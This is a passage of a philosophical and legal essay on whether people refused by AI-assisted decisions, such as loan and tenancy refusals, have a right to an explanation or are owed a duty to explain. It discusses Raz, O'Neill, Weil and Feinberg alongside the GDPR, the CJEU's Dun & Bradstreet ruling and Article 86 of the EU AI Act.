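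Explanations may even persuade people who ought to object. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) identifies four functions of giving reasons in law: improving decisions, helping people to challenge them, respecting the agency of both sides and strengthening the decision-maker's authority. It argues that explanations a machine generates for ordinary users are good only at strengthening authority. A judge who has to write an opinion may change her mind as she writes, but a model returns 0.71 whether or not a program will later explain the figure. The people who choose the model are more like the judge, however. A manager who has to defend the 0.75 cut-off in writing may choose it more carefully. The objection therefore applies more to automatic letters about a model's output than to a bank's own account of its rules.

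### Justification instead of explanation

Explaining the model may also be the wrong aim. Babic and colleagues think people subject to AI-based decisions should have a right to a justification, meaning an ethically acceptable case for how a system distributes benefits and harms. They imagine Tom, a patient who is low in the queue for a kidney. A list of the features that lowered his position would not tell him whether that position was fair. The hospital should instead tell him how it weighs patients' need, their chances of a successful transplant and the years they would gain, and what it refuses to consider, such as race. Understanding a system does not make it acceptable. If an otherwise fair and perfectly transparent system gave people who drive red sports cars a worse chance of a kidney, patients who understood it would trust it less.

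Babic and colleagues leave open when decision-makers should have to justify themselves. Nobody needs a justification for every trade that a high-speed trading program makes. If a hospital refuses someone scarce treatment, that person may have an automatic right to a justification. In less serious cases, people could apply for one, much as they apply to an appeals court. A justification gives others something to scrutinise and makes society stop and think. It may also show respect for the person even if she can do nothing with it, so this right could cover the applicant who is too old to borrow elsewhere.

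This proposal resembles Vredenburgh's, since her normative explanations also give the reasons for a rule. The two differ when the rule is bad, because a bank can explain a bad rule but can't justify it. A right to justification might then give rejected applicants only an admission that the bank has no justification, unless the right also required the bank to disclose the rule.

A justification may also be unrelated to what produced the decision. Babic and colleagues accept this, because appeals judges ignore motives too, but they concede that evidence of a bribe would be relevant. Suppose the model marked the applicant down for her postcode and the bank justifies the refusal by pointing to her debts. Heavy debts may be an adequate ground for refusal, but if the model would have approved someone with the same debts in a richer street, the bank has not applied the standard it defends. To discover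 this, someone must ask what difference the postcode made, which is a causal question. So people sometimes need a causal explanation to tell whether a justification is honest.

### Keeping the model out of the refusal

The procedural arguments for explanation don't depend on results. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking* classifies accuracy and non-discrimination as substantive fairness, and due process, human oversight and the right to an explanation as procedural fairness. Buijsman cites Denise Meyerson and Catriona Mackenzie's view that defendants should have a chance to be heard even if the court would reach the right verdict without hearing them.

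Buijsman nevertheless thinks that institutions can use opaque AI, as long as people can explain the final decision without referring to the AI. One health insurer uses a model to score claims. The insurer automatically pays claims with high scores, and employees evaluate the rest without AI, so they can explain every rejection. Another system suggests which tests to run on a patient who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but leaves the diagnosis to doctors, who can explain it using test results they understand.

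A bank could copy the insurer by approving everyone who scores above 0.85 and having staff read the other applications without seeing the scores. But the staff would know that the model had not approved these applicants, and might be suspicious of them. The arrangement also works only if approving one person does not reduce another's chances. If a model automatically fills six of the ten places on a job shortlist, rejected candidates will want to know why those six got in, and no employee can tell them.

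Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system leads to better results, even after counting its effects on human judgement and the correction of mistakes, outcomes give no reason to reject it. The argument for explanation would then have to rest on procedure alone.

### Whether the objections also defeat a duty

If correlativity is true, an argument that the applicant has no claim to an explanation is also an argument that the bank doesn't owe her one. Karlan and Kugelberg's conclusion would then count against a general directed duty as much as against a right. It would not count against an undirected duty, such as a duty to publish approval rates for the sake of an honest credit market. It also would not rule out a duty to explain in special cases, such as when an applicant has good evidence of a mistake and only an explanation could settle whether there was one.

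The most sweeping objection is that explanation is impossible, and nobody has a duty to do the impossible. But a bank that can't explain its refusals chose its model, and it may have breached an earlier duty not to use that model to refuse people. Similarly, an airline that sells the same seat twice can't carry both passengers, yet it still wrongs the one it leaves behind, and it should not have sold the second ticket.

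The burden of explaining decisions is a better objection to a right than to a duty, at least on Taylor's view that a right exists only if the case for it justifies the burden. A prima facie duty can exist even when the burden outweighs it, so the bank would still have a reason to do something less burdensome, such as showing the applicant the figures it used. This contrast disappears if claims are also defeasible, as Rubel and colleagues hold, because the burden would then outweigh the applicant's claim without abolishing it.

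The objection that explanations are a poor means to fairness or accuracy defeats any right or duty that rests only on those goals, but not a duty that rests on respect for the person. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues point out that supreme courts give reasons even though no one can appeal their decisions. The losing side may have no further use for those reasons, but few people would accept judges leaving them out to save time.

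## Whether rights or duties come first

If the bank owes the loan applicant an explanation, then by correlativity she has a claim to one. Although the duty and the claim always go together, one can still produce the other. Raz (1988), in *The Nature of Rights*, imagines owning every house in a street. If he bought the houses one by one, he owns the street because he owns the houses. If he inherited the whole street from his grandfather, he owns each house because he owns the street. In both cases he owns the street exactly when he owns all the houses, so we have to know how he came to own them to tell which ownership explains the other.

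Correlativity also doesn't determine whether the applicant's claim or the bank's duty comes first, so we have to ask what justifies the duty and whether her right is part of that justification. Philosophers have given four main answers: rights ground duties, duties come first, the two are a single relation seen from two sides, or some further fact, such as one of the applicant's interests, grounds both.

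### Rights as grounds of duties

On Raz's definition, a person has a right if some aspect of her well-being is, other things being equal, a sufficient reason for holding that someone else has a duty. Her interest justifies the right, and the right justifies duties, usually several. For instance, the right to personal security justifies duties not to assault or imprison people, but not a duty to protect them from every accident.

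Nobody can list these duties once and for all, because new circumstances can create new ones. Raz's own example concerns explanations. The right to take part in politics is not new, but he thinks that only in modern states, with their enormous bureaucracies, does it require the government to publish its plans before a decision and its reasons afterwards, except in cases such as defence secrets. A defender of explanations could argue similarly about lending. If applicants have always had a right to fair consideration, the bank may have acquired a duty to explain its refusals when it began using a model that nobody there could understand.

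The Scottish legal philosopher Neil MacCormick argued that a right can exist before anyone has the corresponding duty. In Scots law, when someone dies without a will, the children acquire their right to inherit at the moment of death, but the executor who must hand over the estate is appointed only later, partly because the children have that right. *Rights, Abstraction, and Correlativity* (Jonker, 2017) defends correlativity against counterexamples from Raz and MacCormick by allowing rights and duties to be general, unspecified or indefinite. On this approach, the children's right corresponds from the start to a duty of whoever turns out to be the executor. That may save correlativity, but it doesn't refute MacCormick's view that the right comes first, since the unspecified duty could still exist because of the right.

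A more serious worry is that the right may be an unnecessary step. If the applicant's interest in correcting mistakes is weighty enough to bind the bank, the bank's duty could follow directly from that interest. Raz accepts that rights are typically intermediate conclusions in arguments from ultimate values to duties. He thinks this makes them useful, because people who disagree about the values can agree on the right and refer to it without reopening the argument. For example, Vredenburgh could endorse a right to an explanation for the sake of self-advocacy, Vaassen for the sake of planning, and Kim and Routledge as part of consent. Raz therefore puts rights before duties, but he also holds a version of the view that an interest lies behind both.

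### Weil and O'Neill on obligations

In *The Need for Roots*, written in 1943, Weil puts obligations first, partly because a right has an effect only when other people recognise that they are obliged to do something. She thinks an obligation that nobody recognises keeps its full force, while an unrecognised right "is not worth very much". But this compares the moral force of an obligation with the practical effect of a right. If the bank doesn't recognise its obligation to explain, the applicant gets no explanation, however much force the obligation has. The applicant's unrecognised right is equally ineffective, and may have just as much moral force.

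She also argues that a man alone in the universe would have no rights but would still have obligations. Burns (1993) defends this argument in *Justice and Impersonality* and suggests that such a person ought to look after their health and not waste their abilities. If so, some duties exist without rights, but these are duties to oneself, or perhaps to nobody. Someone alone in the universe would have no duty to explain a loan refusal, because there would be no applicant to refuse. The duty to explain and the matching right disappear together, so the example doesn't help settle which comes first.

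Weil is also less one-sided than the sentence Brand and Nannini quote suggests. She goes on to say that "rights" and "obligations" only express different points of view, since my obligation to you is, from your side, your right. Although she believes that the basic obligation to respect every human being has no foundation in this world, she works out what it requires by looking at human needs, beginning with hunger. Burns mentions that Weil counts truth among the needs of the soul. An obligation to meet the applicant's need for the truth is fairly close to a duty based on her interest in it.

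Onora O'Neill offers a stronger argument for starting with obligations, based on a contrast between rights to be left alone and rights to goods or services. Everybody has a duty not to assault anyone, so if a man is assaulted, some particular person has violated his right, even if there are no courts and nobody ever finds out who did it. But not everyone can have a duty to provide food or medical care to everyone else, so that duty has to fall on particular people or institutions. Until it does, a hungry man can't identify a violator even in principle. He has no one to claim food from, release from the duty or take to court. O'Neill concludes that announcing such a right achieves little until someone works out who is obliged to do what, and for whom. She adds that people who begin with rights easily overlook duties to help others that no individual can claim.

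An explanation is a service, so this argument applies to it. Suppose a charter declares that everyone has a right to an explanation of AI decisions about them, and a landlord rejects a tenant because of her score. He bought the score from a screening firm, which licensed the model from a developer and bought the tenant's records from a data broker. The landlord can't explain the score, the screening firm doesn't know why he set the threshold where he did, and the developer and the broker have never heard of his building. All four can truthfully say that the charter doesn't mention them. O'Neill's difficulty hardly arises in the loan case, because the woman applied to the bank and the bank refused her, which makes it the obvious party to explain the refusal.

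The tenant could reply, using Raz's theory, that a right can be a reason for imposing a new duty as well as for judging that someone already has one. The role of rights in justifying new duties matters in institutions such as states and universities, where officials often should not act on a new duty until the proper body has recognised it. When Raz was writing, English law recognised a right to political participation but did not require the government to publish the reasons for its decisions. He thought the right gave Parliament and the courts grounds for creating that requirement. Similarly, the tenant's right could exist before any firm had a duty to explain her score, and could be the reason for a legislature to assign that duty to a firm.

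O'Neill could answer that the tenant does hold this right against someone, namely the legislature, which ought to assign the duty to explain and can be blamed if it doesn't. The two positions are then close. Both imply that somebody should give one of the firms the job, and they differ mainly over whether to call the tenant's position a right in the meantime. Feinberg (1970), in *The Nature and Value of Rights*, treats this largely as a matter of words. He speaks of a "manifesto sense" of rights, in which people describe unmet needs as rights although nobody yet has a duty to meet them. He forgives this usage because it is an effective way to say that governments should treat those needs as potential rights. But the two positions still disagree about whether the legislature wrongs the tenant by doing nothing. It does if she already has a right. If there are only good reasons for a scheme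 of explanations, the legislature may be acting badly without wronging her in particular.

### A world without claims

Feinberg's better-known argument shows why it matters whether anyone is wronged. He imagines a place called Nowheresville, whose inhabitants are at least as kind as we are. They obey the law, give to charity and keep their agreements. But they owe these duties to God, a sovereign or no one in particular, and never to one another. Motorists stop at red lights because the law requires it, and if one runs a red light and hits another, the injured driver has no complaint against him. Good workers deserve a reward, but they don't feel aggrieved if their masters forget it.

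According to Feinberg, these people lack the activity of claiming. If Smith owes Jones five dollars, any bystander can claim that the money belongs to Jones, but only Jones, or someone acting for him, can claim the money. Feinberg thinks self-respect depends on the ability to make such claims, and that respecting people may simply mean seeing them as potential makers of claims. He also describes a small boy who has kicked his brother. The boy willingly apologises to his father, whose love he wants back, but hates having to apologise to his brother, because that would mean admitting that his brother is someone he can wrong.

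A bank in Nowheresville could behave in the same way. It might explain every refusal because a regulator told it to, and apologise to the regulator if it missed one. The applicant could report the lapse, as anyone could, but she couldn't complain that the bank had wronged her. A theory that gave the bank only undirected duties, or only duties to the public, would leave her in this position.

The inhabitants might still have self-respect, since they can criticise people who neglect their duties. Weil would also dislike the remedy. Burns reports her view that people always assert rights in a tone of contention, like a boy checking whether his brother got a bigger slice of cake. Weil contrasts the boy's complaint with the cry "Why am I being hurt?", which she thinks comes from a deeper part of the soul and is always a sign of injustice. For some victims, such as the girl forced into prostitution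 in her example, talk of rights is absurdly inadequate. But it suits the applicant rather well. If the bank lent to a man with the same debts and credit history, she is asking the same question as the boy, and it is a reasonable one.

Feinberg's thought experiment supports directed duties, but it doesn't show that rights come before them, as he believes. He writes that a creditor's right and a debtor's duty are the same relation from two vantage points, then adds that the right is "somehow prior", since the debtor has to pay only because something is due to the creditor. But saying that something is due to the creditor already describes a directed duty. So the bank must explain because it owes her an explanation, which leaves open whether her claim came first. He also points out that the debtor is bound while the creditor is free to insist, wait or forget the debt. That asymmetry is real,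 but the creditor may acquire this freedom at the same moment the debtor becomes bound, when the money changes hands.

### A single relation and what lies behind it

If a claim and a directed duty are the same relation, as Simon May holds, neither can ground the other, because nothing grounds itself. Gilbert (2025), in *Rights and Demands*, cites Matthew Kramer's comparison with a slope, which goes up from one end and down from the other. The upward slope did not produce the downward one, but we can still ask what produced the hill, just as we can ask what grounds the relation between the person with the claim and the person with the duty.

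For duties, this becomes the question of why a duty is owed to one person and not another. *Directed Duties* (May 2015) discusses three kinds of theory and finds serious difficulties in all of them. Roughly, on a control theory the bank owes its duty to whoever can waive or enforce it, on a demand theory to whoever has the standing to demand an explanation, and on an interest theory to the person whose interests justify the duty. The philosopher Gilbert comes closest to the demand theory. For her, my duty to you simply is the counterpart of your standing to demand that I act, rather than a plain duty that something else directs at you. This describes the applicant's position well, but does not explain why the applicant has that standing and her neighbour does not.

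An interest theory can explain a duty by the interests it serves, but it sometimes picks out the wrong person as the one to whom the duty is owed. Cruft repeats Raz's example of child benefit, which the British state owes to parents, who can complain if the money doesn't arrive, though the reason for paying it is the child's welfare. Similarly, the manager who kept Mikhail Arroyo out of his mother's building may have owed her an explanation largely because of what was at stake for him. In Cruft's view, a natural duty is always owed to the person whose good grounds it, and a duty can be owed to someone else only if people created it, for example by passing a law.

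Cruft's own theory explains both rights and duties in terms of reasons. A reason is a duty if others should give no weight to the agent's mere unwillingness to act on it. If a woman has a good reason to repaint her ugly garden wall but decides not to, her neighbours should give her decision some weight. But if she has promised someone a spare sheet of paper, her mere unwillingness to hand it over should be given none. Similarly, a regulator should give some weight to the bank's wish not to explain its refusals if the bank merely has a good reason to explain them, but none if it has a duty to. Even then, the cost of explaining and other customers' privacy may still count against explaining.

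The view that a claim-right and its duty are one relation fits well with the view that something else grounds that relation, and together they seem the best account of directed duties. Raz's claim that rights ground duties can also be true, because he uses "right" in a different sense. His rights are general and ground many duties, while May's claim-right is the other side of a single duty. For example, the applicant's general right to fair consideration may ground a duty to tell her which debt ratio the bank recorded, and that duty comes with its own claim. *Rights Correlativity* (Frydrych 2017) usefully distinguishes whether correlative positions are mirror images from whether they must exist together. When Raz says that rights come before duties, he is mostly denying that they are mirror images. Their disagreement is verbal to that extent, because May need not assert that rights in Raz's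 sense mirror duties.

### Brand and Nannini's priority of duties

Brand and Nannini call obligations the bedrock on which people uphold rights. Yet they also accept May's view that the bank's duty to the applicant can't take precedence over her claim. They even infer the duty from the claim in their example of the business owner's loan, where she demands a review on the merits and the bank "thus" has a duty to provide one.

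Duties might still come first in that there are more of them. Perhaps a developer ought to build models that people can understand even if no particular applicant has a claim to that. A list of rights would then omit this duty. Weil's man alone in the universe and O'Neill's duties to help both suggest this kind of priority. But Brand and Nannini state in a footnote that they will consider only duties paired with rights, which excludes the cases where a theory of duties would differ most from a theory of rights.

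Brand and Nannini's position makes more sense if it is about how rights take effect. An applicant's right to fair treatment is worth little if the employee can't tell whether the model treated her fairly, and explanations help him to tell. Defenders of rights can agree with this. Alternatively, Brand and Nannini may mean that the duty to explain derives from an earlier duty to judge applications on their merits. But a right to an explanation derives in the same way from a right to have one's application judged on its merits. Raz would call it a derivative right, which rests on a core right. Both derivations go from fair treatment to explanation, and neither goes from a duty to a right.

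Brand and Nannini's appeal to reciprocity, the requirement that both parties could exchange roles, doesn't put duties first either. Raz observes that if people can have duties only to members of their own moral community, only those members can have rights, because rights are grounds of duties. Someone who begins with rights can therefore accept reciprocity as a condition on both rights and duties. Brand and Nannini's real differences with Vredenburgh are over what the duty rests on and whose understanding comes first. These differences would remain if Brand and Nannini rewrote their paper in terms of rights.

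### Changing the loan case

If it mattered in practice whether rights or duties come first, changing the details of the loan case should reveal a difference. Suppose the applicant tells the bank that she would rather not know why it turned her down. If the bank owes the explanation to her, she can normally release the bank from that duty, as a creditor can forgive a debt, whether we begin with her right or with the bank's duty to her. But she can't release the bank from a duty it owes to the public or to nobody in particular, such as a duty to publish its lending criteria. Declining to read an explanation also doesn't give the employee permission to skip her file.

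People can't waive some rights, however. Raz thinks that the right to education grounds a duty to provide opportunities to each person, whether that person wants them or not. Suppose lenders print a waiver of the right to an explanation just above the signature line, and 970 of every 1,000 applicants sign it without reading it. If the purpose of explanations is to limit lenders' discretion, as Vredenburgh argues, there is a good case for making such waivers invalid. If their purpose is to let the applicant understand her own situation, and she has thought about it and doesn't want an explanation, it is hard to see why the bank should insist on giving her one. In this case, what the bank should do depends on the reason for the right, not on whether the right or the duty comes first.

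In another version, the woman never learns that the bank assessed her. It runs its model on all its customers to decide who will be offered a low-interest loan, and she isn't selected. Feinberg says that people can have claims they don't know about, so she may have one. But a rule that makes the bank explain itself on request would be useless to her, because she doesn't know there is anything to ask about. She needs a rule that makes the bank tell people when it has scored them. Either rule can be based on a right or a duty. A right can include a right to be notified, and a duty can depend on a request, as an employee's duty to carry out a task depends on the employer's asking for it. Weil's remark about unrecognised rights may seem plausible because people can easily associate rights with explanation on request and duties with notification. The choice between these rules matters a great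 deal to the woman, but it is a choice about what the bank has to do, not about whether rights or duties come first.

Suppose next that the bank stops explaining its refusals and nobody complains. If the bank owed the applicants explanations, it still wrongs them, because their silence isn't a waiver. They may not know that they could object, or may fear hurting their chances next time. It is harder to say who else can object. A journalist can point out that the bank is neglecting its duty, just as a bystander can point out that Smith owes Jones money, but she can't demand the applicants' explanations as her due. If the bank is powerful enough to have duties to the public as well, she has a complaint of her own as a citizen. Who can object therefore depends on whether the bank has duties to the applicants alone or also to the public, and a theorist on either side of the priority dispute can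 accept either view.

Finally, it may be impossible to identify anyone responsible. O'Neill's argument helps to separate not knowing who made a mistake from having nobody to answer for it. If a clerk typed 0.42 for 0.24 and the bank can't discover which clerk it was, the bank can still answer for the mistake. Weil would put this last point differently, because she thinks that only human beings, not organisations as such, have obligations. For her, the bank's duty has to consist of the duties of the people who run it. If the manager who chose the model has retired, she would need to show that the new manager took over the duty to explain it. Raz allows that corporations can have duties themselves, so on his view the bank owes the explanation whoever is in charge. This substantive disagreement is about who can have duties, not about whether rights or duties come first.

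The rejected tenant's case is different because nobody may have had the job of explaining the score, so here it matters whether we start with rights or duties. Someone who starts with the tenant's right will treat the gap as a failure that somebody must repair, and will ask whether the landlord, the screening firm, the developer or the broker could do it best. This approach risks promising tenants something that no one will deliver. Someone who starts with duties will ask what each party already ought to do, and may conclude that none of them ought to explain the score. But they may stop looking too soon, since the four could have arranged their contracts so that one of them was able to explain it. On either approach, the tenant will get her explanation only when one of the four is required to answer her letter.

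## Who must explain, and to whom

A rule requiring a reply to the applicant's letter must specify who replies and what the reply must contain. In the loan case, the philosophical accounts would specify these roughly as follows.

| Account | Who owes the explanation | To whom | With what content | If nobody asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-advocacy (Vredenburgh) | The bank | Applicants, with free expert help | The lending rules, the reasons for them and how to satisfy them | The bank must still make its rules available |
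| Consent and trust (Kim and Routledge) | The bank, which asked for the data | Everyone whose data it uses | Beforehand, that a model will decide; afterwards, the main factors and an account of any wrong | The bank must still report uses that people could not foresee |
| Agency (Jongepier and Keymolen; Rubel and colleagues; Vaassen) | The bank, which limits her options and holds the facts | The applicant herself | Its reasons, the figures it used and what she could change | Her claim stands unless she prefers not to know |
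| Reciprocity (Brand and Nannini) | The bank | The operator, for the applicant's sake | The data behind the score | The operator needs it before confirming any refusal |
| Consideration and responsibility (Grant and colleagues; Baum and colleagues) | The bank, with the developer's help | The operator, and the applicant only indirectly | What counted for and against her | The operator needs it before each decision |
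| Explicability (Cheon; Hayes) | The bank and the developer | The operator and the applicant, or an expert agency if secrecy is justified | Whatever each of them needs for their task | The agency can inspect the system anyway |
| Publicity (Lazar) | A bank or scoring firm powerful enough to govern | The public or its representatives | The rules, the evidence and who authorised them | The firm must be able to explain if someone does ask |
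| Scepticism (Karlan and Kugelberg; Taylor) | Nobody, as a general rule | Nobody in particular | Audits and published outcomes take its place | Audits do not depend on requests |

In almost every row, the party that must explain is the bank, which chose the model, set the cut-off and sent the refusal. The audience varies more, so a bank that explained its decision to only one audience could meet its duty on one account and breach it on another. But every account that recognises a duty leaves the bank with some obligation even if the applicants say nothing.

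The table assumes that the bank can explain its model, that an employee handles the file, and that the decision is clearly the bank's. Any of these assumptions can be false.

### A vendor's secret model

Suppose the software firm won't tell the bank how its model works. The bank still knows which debt ratio it recorded and why it chose its cut-off, and can tell the applicant both. It can also find out what would have changed her score by running her form again with different figures. If the form has 20 items and the bank tries five other values for each, that takes 100 runs. Changing two items at a time takes 4,750 runs (190 pairs with 25 combinations each), which is a small job for a computer. So a secret model need not prevent a counterfactual explanation, unless the licence forbids such testing.

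Other facts are harder to get. Only the developer knows which past borrowers it trained the model on, and so whether they included many people like the applicant. The developer probably doesn't owe her this information directly, because she has no agreement with it and it made no decision about her. More plausibly, it owes the information to the bank, which then has to answer to her, much as a parts supplier answers to a carmaker and the carmaker to the driver.

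If the bank's contract doesn't entitle it to the information, the applicant can complain only about the bank. That seems fair if the bank could have insisted on better terms before buying. It is less fair to a small bank in a market where three vendors supply everyone and all keep their models secret. In that case a legislature would have to impose a duty on the vendors, because no customer can bargain for one.

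### A decision without an operator

If the software sends out refusals by itself, there is no operator to receive the explanation, as some accounts require. The bank still has a duty to explain on the other accounts, but a person has to carry it out. A call-centre worker who can only read out the score of 0.71 can't help an applicant who has spotted a typing error. The applicant needs someone with the authority to correct the error and run the model again.

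Such a person need not cost more than an operator who confirms every refusal. Suppose the bank refuses 1,000 people and 60 of them write back. Spending 20 minutes on each letter takes 20 hours, while spending two minutes on each of the 1,000 files takes more than 33 hours. Those who write back each get ten times as much attention, and the bank spends less money. But no one considers the other 940, and on the accounts based on reciprocity or consideration, the bank wrongs them even if every refusal was correct.

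### Many hands

The case of the rejected tenant is harder, because several firms each did part of the work. Suppose the data broker's file wrongly includes another woman's eviction. The developer's model takes off 90 points for an eviction, so the screening firm gives the tenant a score of 550 instead of 640, and the landlord accepts nobody below 600. To work out what happened, the tenant needs to know about the eviction on her file, the 90 points and the threshold. A truthful answer from the broker, the developer or the landlord alone could give her just one of these facts.

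Explanations can even make it harder to see who is responsible for a decision. In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue that a system that seems to give reasons for its decisions will look like an agent that people can blame. They draw on Scanlon's view that blame responds to a person's reasons for acting. They also worry that explanations can shift blame to decision subjects. If an applicant learns that a lower debt ratio would have got her the loan, she may seem to have been in control all along, and the refusal may look like her own fault. Since developers decide what the explanations show, they could use the system or the applicant as a scapegoat.

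The evidence for the first worry is partly indirect. Lima and colleagues cite a study in which people blamed AI systems that make bail decisions about as much as human judges, whether or not the systems provided explanations. Still, the Apple Card case shows how easily a company can point to its algorithm. It would help a little to write "We refused you because your debts were too high" instead of "the system determined that you do not qualify", because the first wording names someone who can be wrong. Lima and colleagues go further and call for models that people can understand directly and for binding regulation of those who design them.

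A firm may also have to answer for a decision even if it was not at fault. Lima and colleagues mention a proposal that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance for what an autonomous weapon does, and they report that some makers of self-driving cars have promised to answer for accidents. Similarly, one of the tenant's four firms could take on the duty to explain her score before anyone knows who made the mistake. The landlord dealt with her directly, but he would need a right to get the facts from the other firms. The screening firm handles thousands of cases and can more easily afford the staff. Until somebody chooses which firm must explain, the tenant faces O'Neill's problem of a duty that nobody has been assigned. European law has made this choice in two different ways.

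### The dispute over the GDPR

The GDPR places its duties on the "controller", the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Under Articles 13 and 14, the controller must tell people if it uses automated decision-making and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved", whether or not they ask. Article 15 gives people a right to obtain the same information on request, along with the data the controller holds about them.

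Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When a controller relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person have a human intervene, state their point of view and contest the decision.

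None of these articles mentions a right to an explanation of a decision. That phrase comes from recital 71, part of the preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but is not binding by itself. In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi disagreed in 2017, arguing that the legislators had kept explanation out of the binding text and that Articles 13 to 15 entitle people to information about how a system works in general, not to the reasons for a particular decision. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that the articles do contain a right to explanation, because information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, such as the right to contest a decision.

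In 2022, Lima and colleagues could still write that courts had not yet interpreted the provisions. Even in 2025, the lawyers Jacopo Dirutigliano and Davide Baldini argued in *The Right to Explanation* (which has the same title as Vredenburgh's article) that Articles 13 to 15 give people information but no substantive right to a detailed explanation.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union reached the opposite conclusion. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian woman, known in the case as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy. She complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order, and in October 2019 a court ruled against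 it. The agency had told CK little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and the information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had said enough. CK went back to court, where an expert listed what she needed: the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert also wanted her to see the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

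The Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of her data it used and how. A formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because people could not readily follow either. The complexity of the system does not excuse the controller from explaining. But it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. In the loan case, this would be the debt ratio of 0.36.

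The Court therefore requires explanations to be both true and intelligible, which Vredenburgh thinks are conflicting demands. Her solution, explaining a complex model with a simpler one, may not meet the Court's requirement, because wherever the two models disagree, the bank has not described the principles it actually applied. A counterfactual avoids this problem because it is short and the bank obtains it by running the complex model, so it is exactly true of that model. However, it does not justify the cut-off of 0.75, and the judgment does not clearly oblige the bank to do so.

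The Court also comes close to Vredenburgh's reasoning when it says the right's main purpose is to let people state their point of view and contest the decision, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. But people have the legal right even if they don't plan to do either. In a 2023 case about medical records, the Court held that people need not give a reason for requesting their data under Article 15. The applicant who is too old to borrow elsewhere could therefore still insist on an explanation.

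She would not need an explanation to discover the typing error. The Court points out that the general right of access in Article 15 lets people check their data for accuracy, whether or not a machine made the decision. Karlan and Kugelberg are correct that a right to explanation would be unnecessary in Europe for this one purpose.

The GDPR words Article 13 as a duty and Article 15 as a right, but the important difference is that someone has to ask for the information under Article 15. The wording itself makes little difference. The Court treats the two articles as parts of a whole, and the maximum fine for infringing either is the same, €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. People can complain to a data protection authority, sue or claim compensation, and the authority can also investigate on its own initiative.

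People who ask for an explanation can wait years for an answer. CK won a final ruling in 2019 and in 2025 was still in court over what that ruling required. But one person's request may help others. Pasquale (2025), in *Data Access and AI Explainability*, reports that unions, journalists and civil society organisations use access requests to expose troubling practices, so an individual right can serve some of the same purposes as a duty to the public.

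### Which firm answers, and the employee's part

CK's claim was against the credit agency, although the phone company refused her. This follows from the Court's 2023 judgment in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that a score itself counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. If the rejected tenant lived in the EU and her landlord relied heavily on her score, she could demand an explanation from the screening firm. The firm could tell her about the eviction and the 90 points, but probably not why the landlord wanted at least 600.

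The loan case is different, because the bank runs the model itself and an employee confirms the result. If he always confirms the model's recommendation, the decision is still automated in substance. If he has the training and authority to depart from the score and examines the file properly, the decision probably falls outside Article 22, and the bank can argue that it owes no explanation of the logic. Awkwardly, the applicant's claim under the GDPR then becomes weaker as the employee considers her more seriously, which is what Brand and Nannini want him to do.

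### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet claimed that it did not have to explain its method because the method was a trade secret. EU law defines a trade secret as information that has commercial value because it is not generally known and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect. Austrian law, as a rule, denied people access to their data if that access would compromise such a secret.

The Court of Justice ruled out this general exclusion. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must hand the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Secrecy can limit the explanation, but it should not be a reason to refuse all information.

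Lazar and Hayes also allow confidential scrutiny by representatives or experts. In their proposals, the confidential body may receive the explanation in place of the public, whereas here it decides how much CK herself receives. This is roughly what we would expect from a prima facie duty of the kind Cheon and Hayes defend, since the competing interest outweighs part of the duty and leaves the rest in force.

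The fear of copying has some basis. A model that adds up three weighted items and a constant has four unknowns, so a competitor who learned the figures and exact scores of four suitably different applicants could work out the whole model. Copying a complex model would take far more letters. Either way, one letter telling an applicant that she needed a debt ratio of 0.36 reveals very little about the model. An authority could reasonably require the bank to send it and let the developer keep the weights secret.

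### A right against the deployer

The EU's AI Act of 2024 addresses decisions in which a human takes part. Under Article 86, people can obtain from the deployer a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right covers only decisions based on the output of a system for one of the "high-risk" uses in Annex III, which include assessing creditworthiness and selecting job applicants. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right, so it roughly covers refusals that an employee confirms after a real review, while the GDPR covers those that software sends by itself.

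Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025), in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for Austria's social affairs ministry, report that Article 86 was negotiated amid disagreement over whether the Act should remain a law on product safety or also give individuals strong rights. The European Parliament added the article in 2023, and neither the Commission's draft nor the Council's position contained anything like it. It is in a section on remedies and contains the only right of its kind in the Act. Wendehorst and Dorffner agree with commentators who think the article belongs beside the deployers' duties in Article 26.

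One of those duties is to tell people that a high-risk system is being used on them, even if it only assists with the decision. Article 13 of the Act also requires developers, which it calls providers, to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output, and to supply instructions for use. If everyone complies, the developer informs the bank, and the bank tells the applicant that it uses a model and explains her refusal if she asks. Without the developer's duty, a vendor's secret model would leave the bank unable to explain the refusal. The applicant has no claim to an explanation from the developer, so she depends on the bank to use its own claim against the developer.

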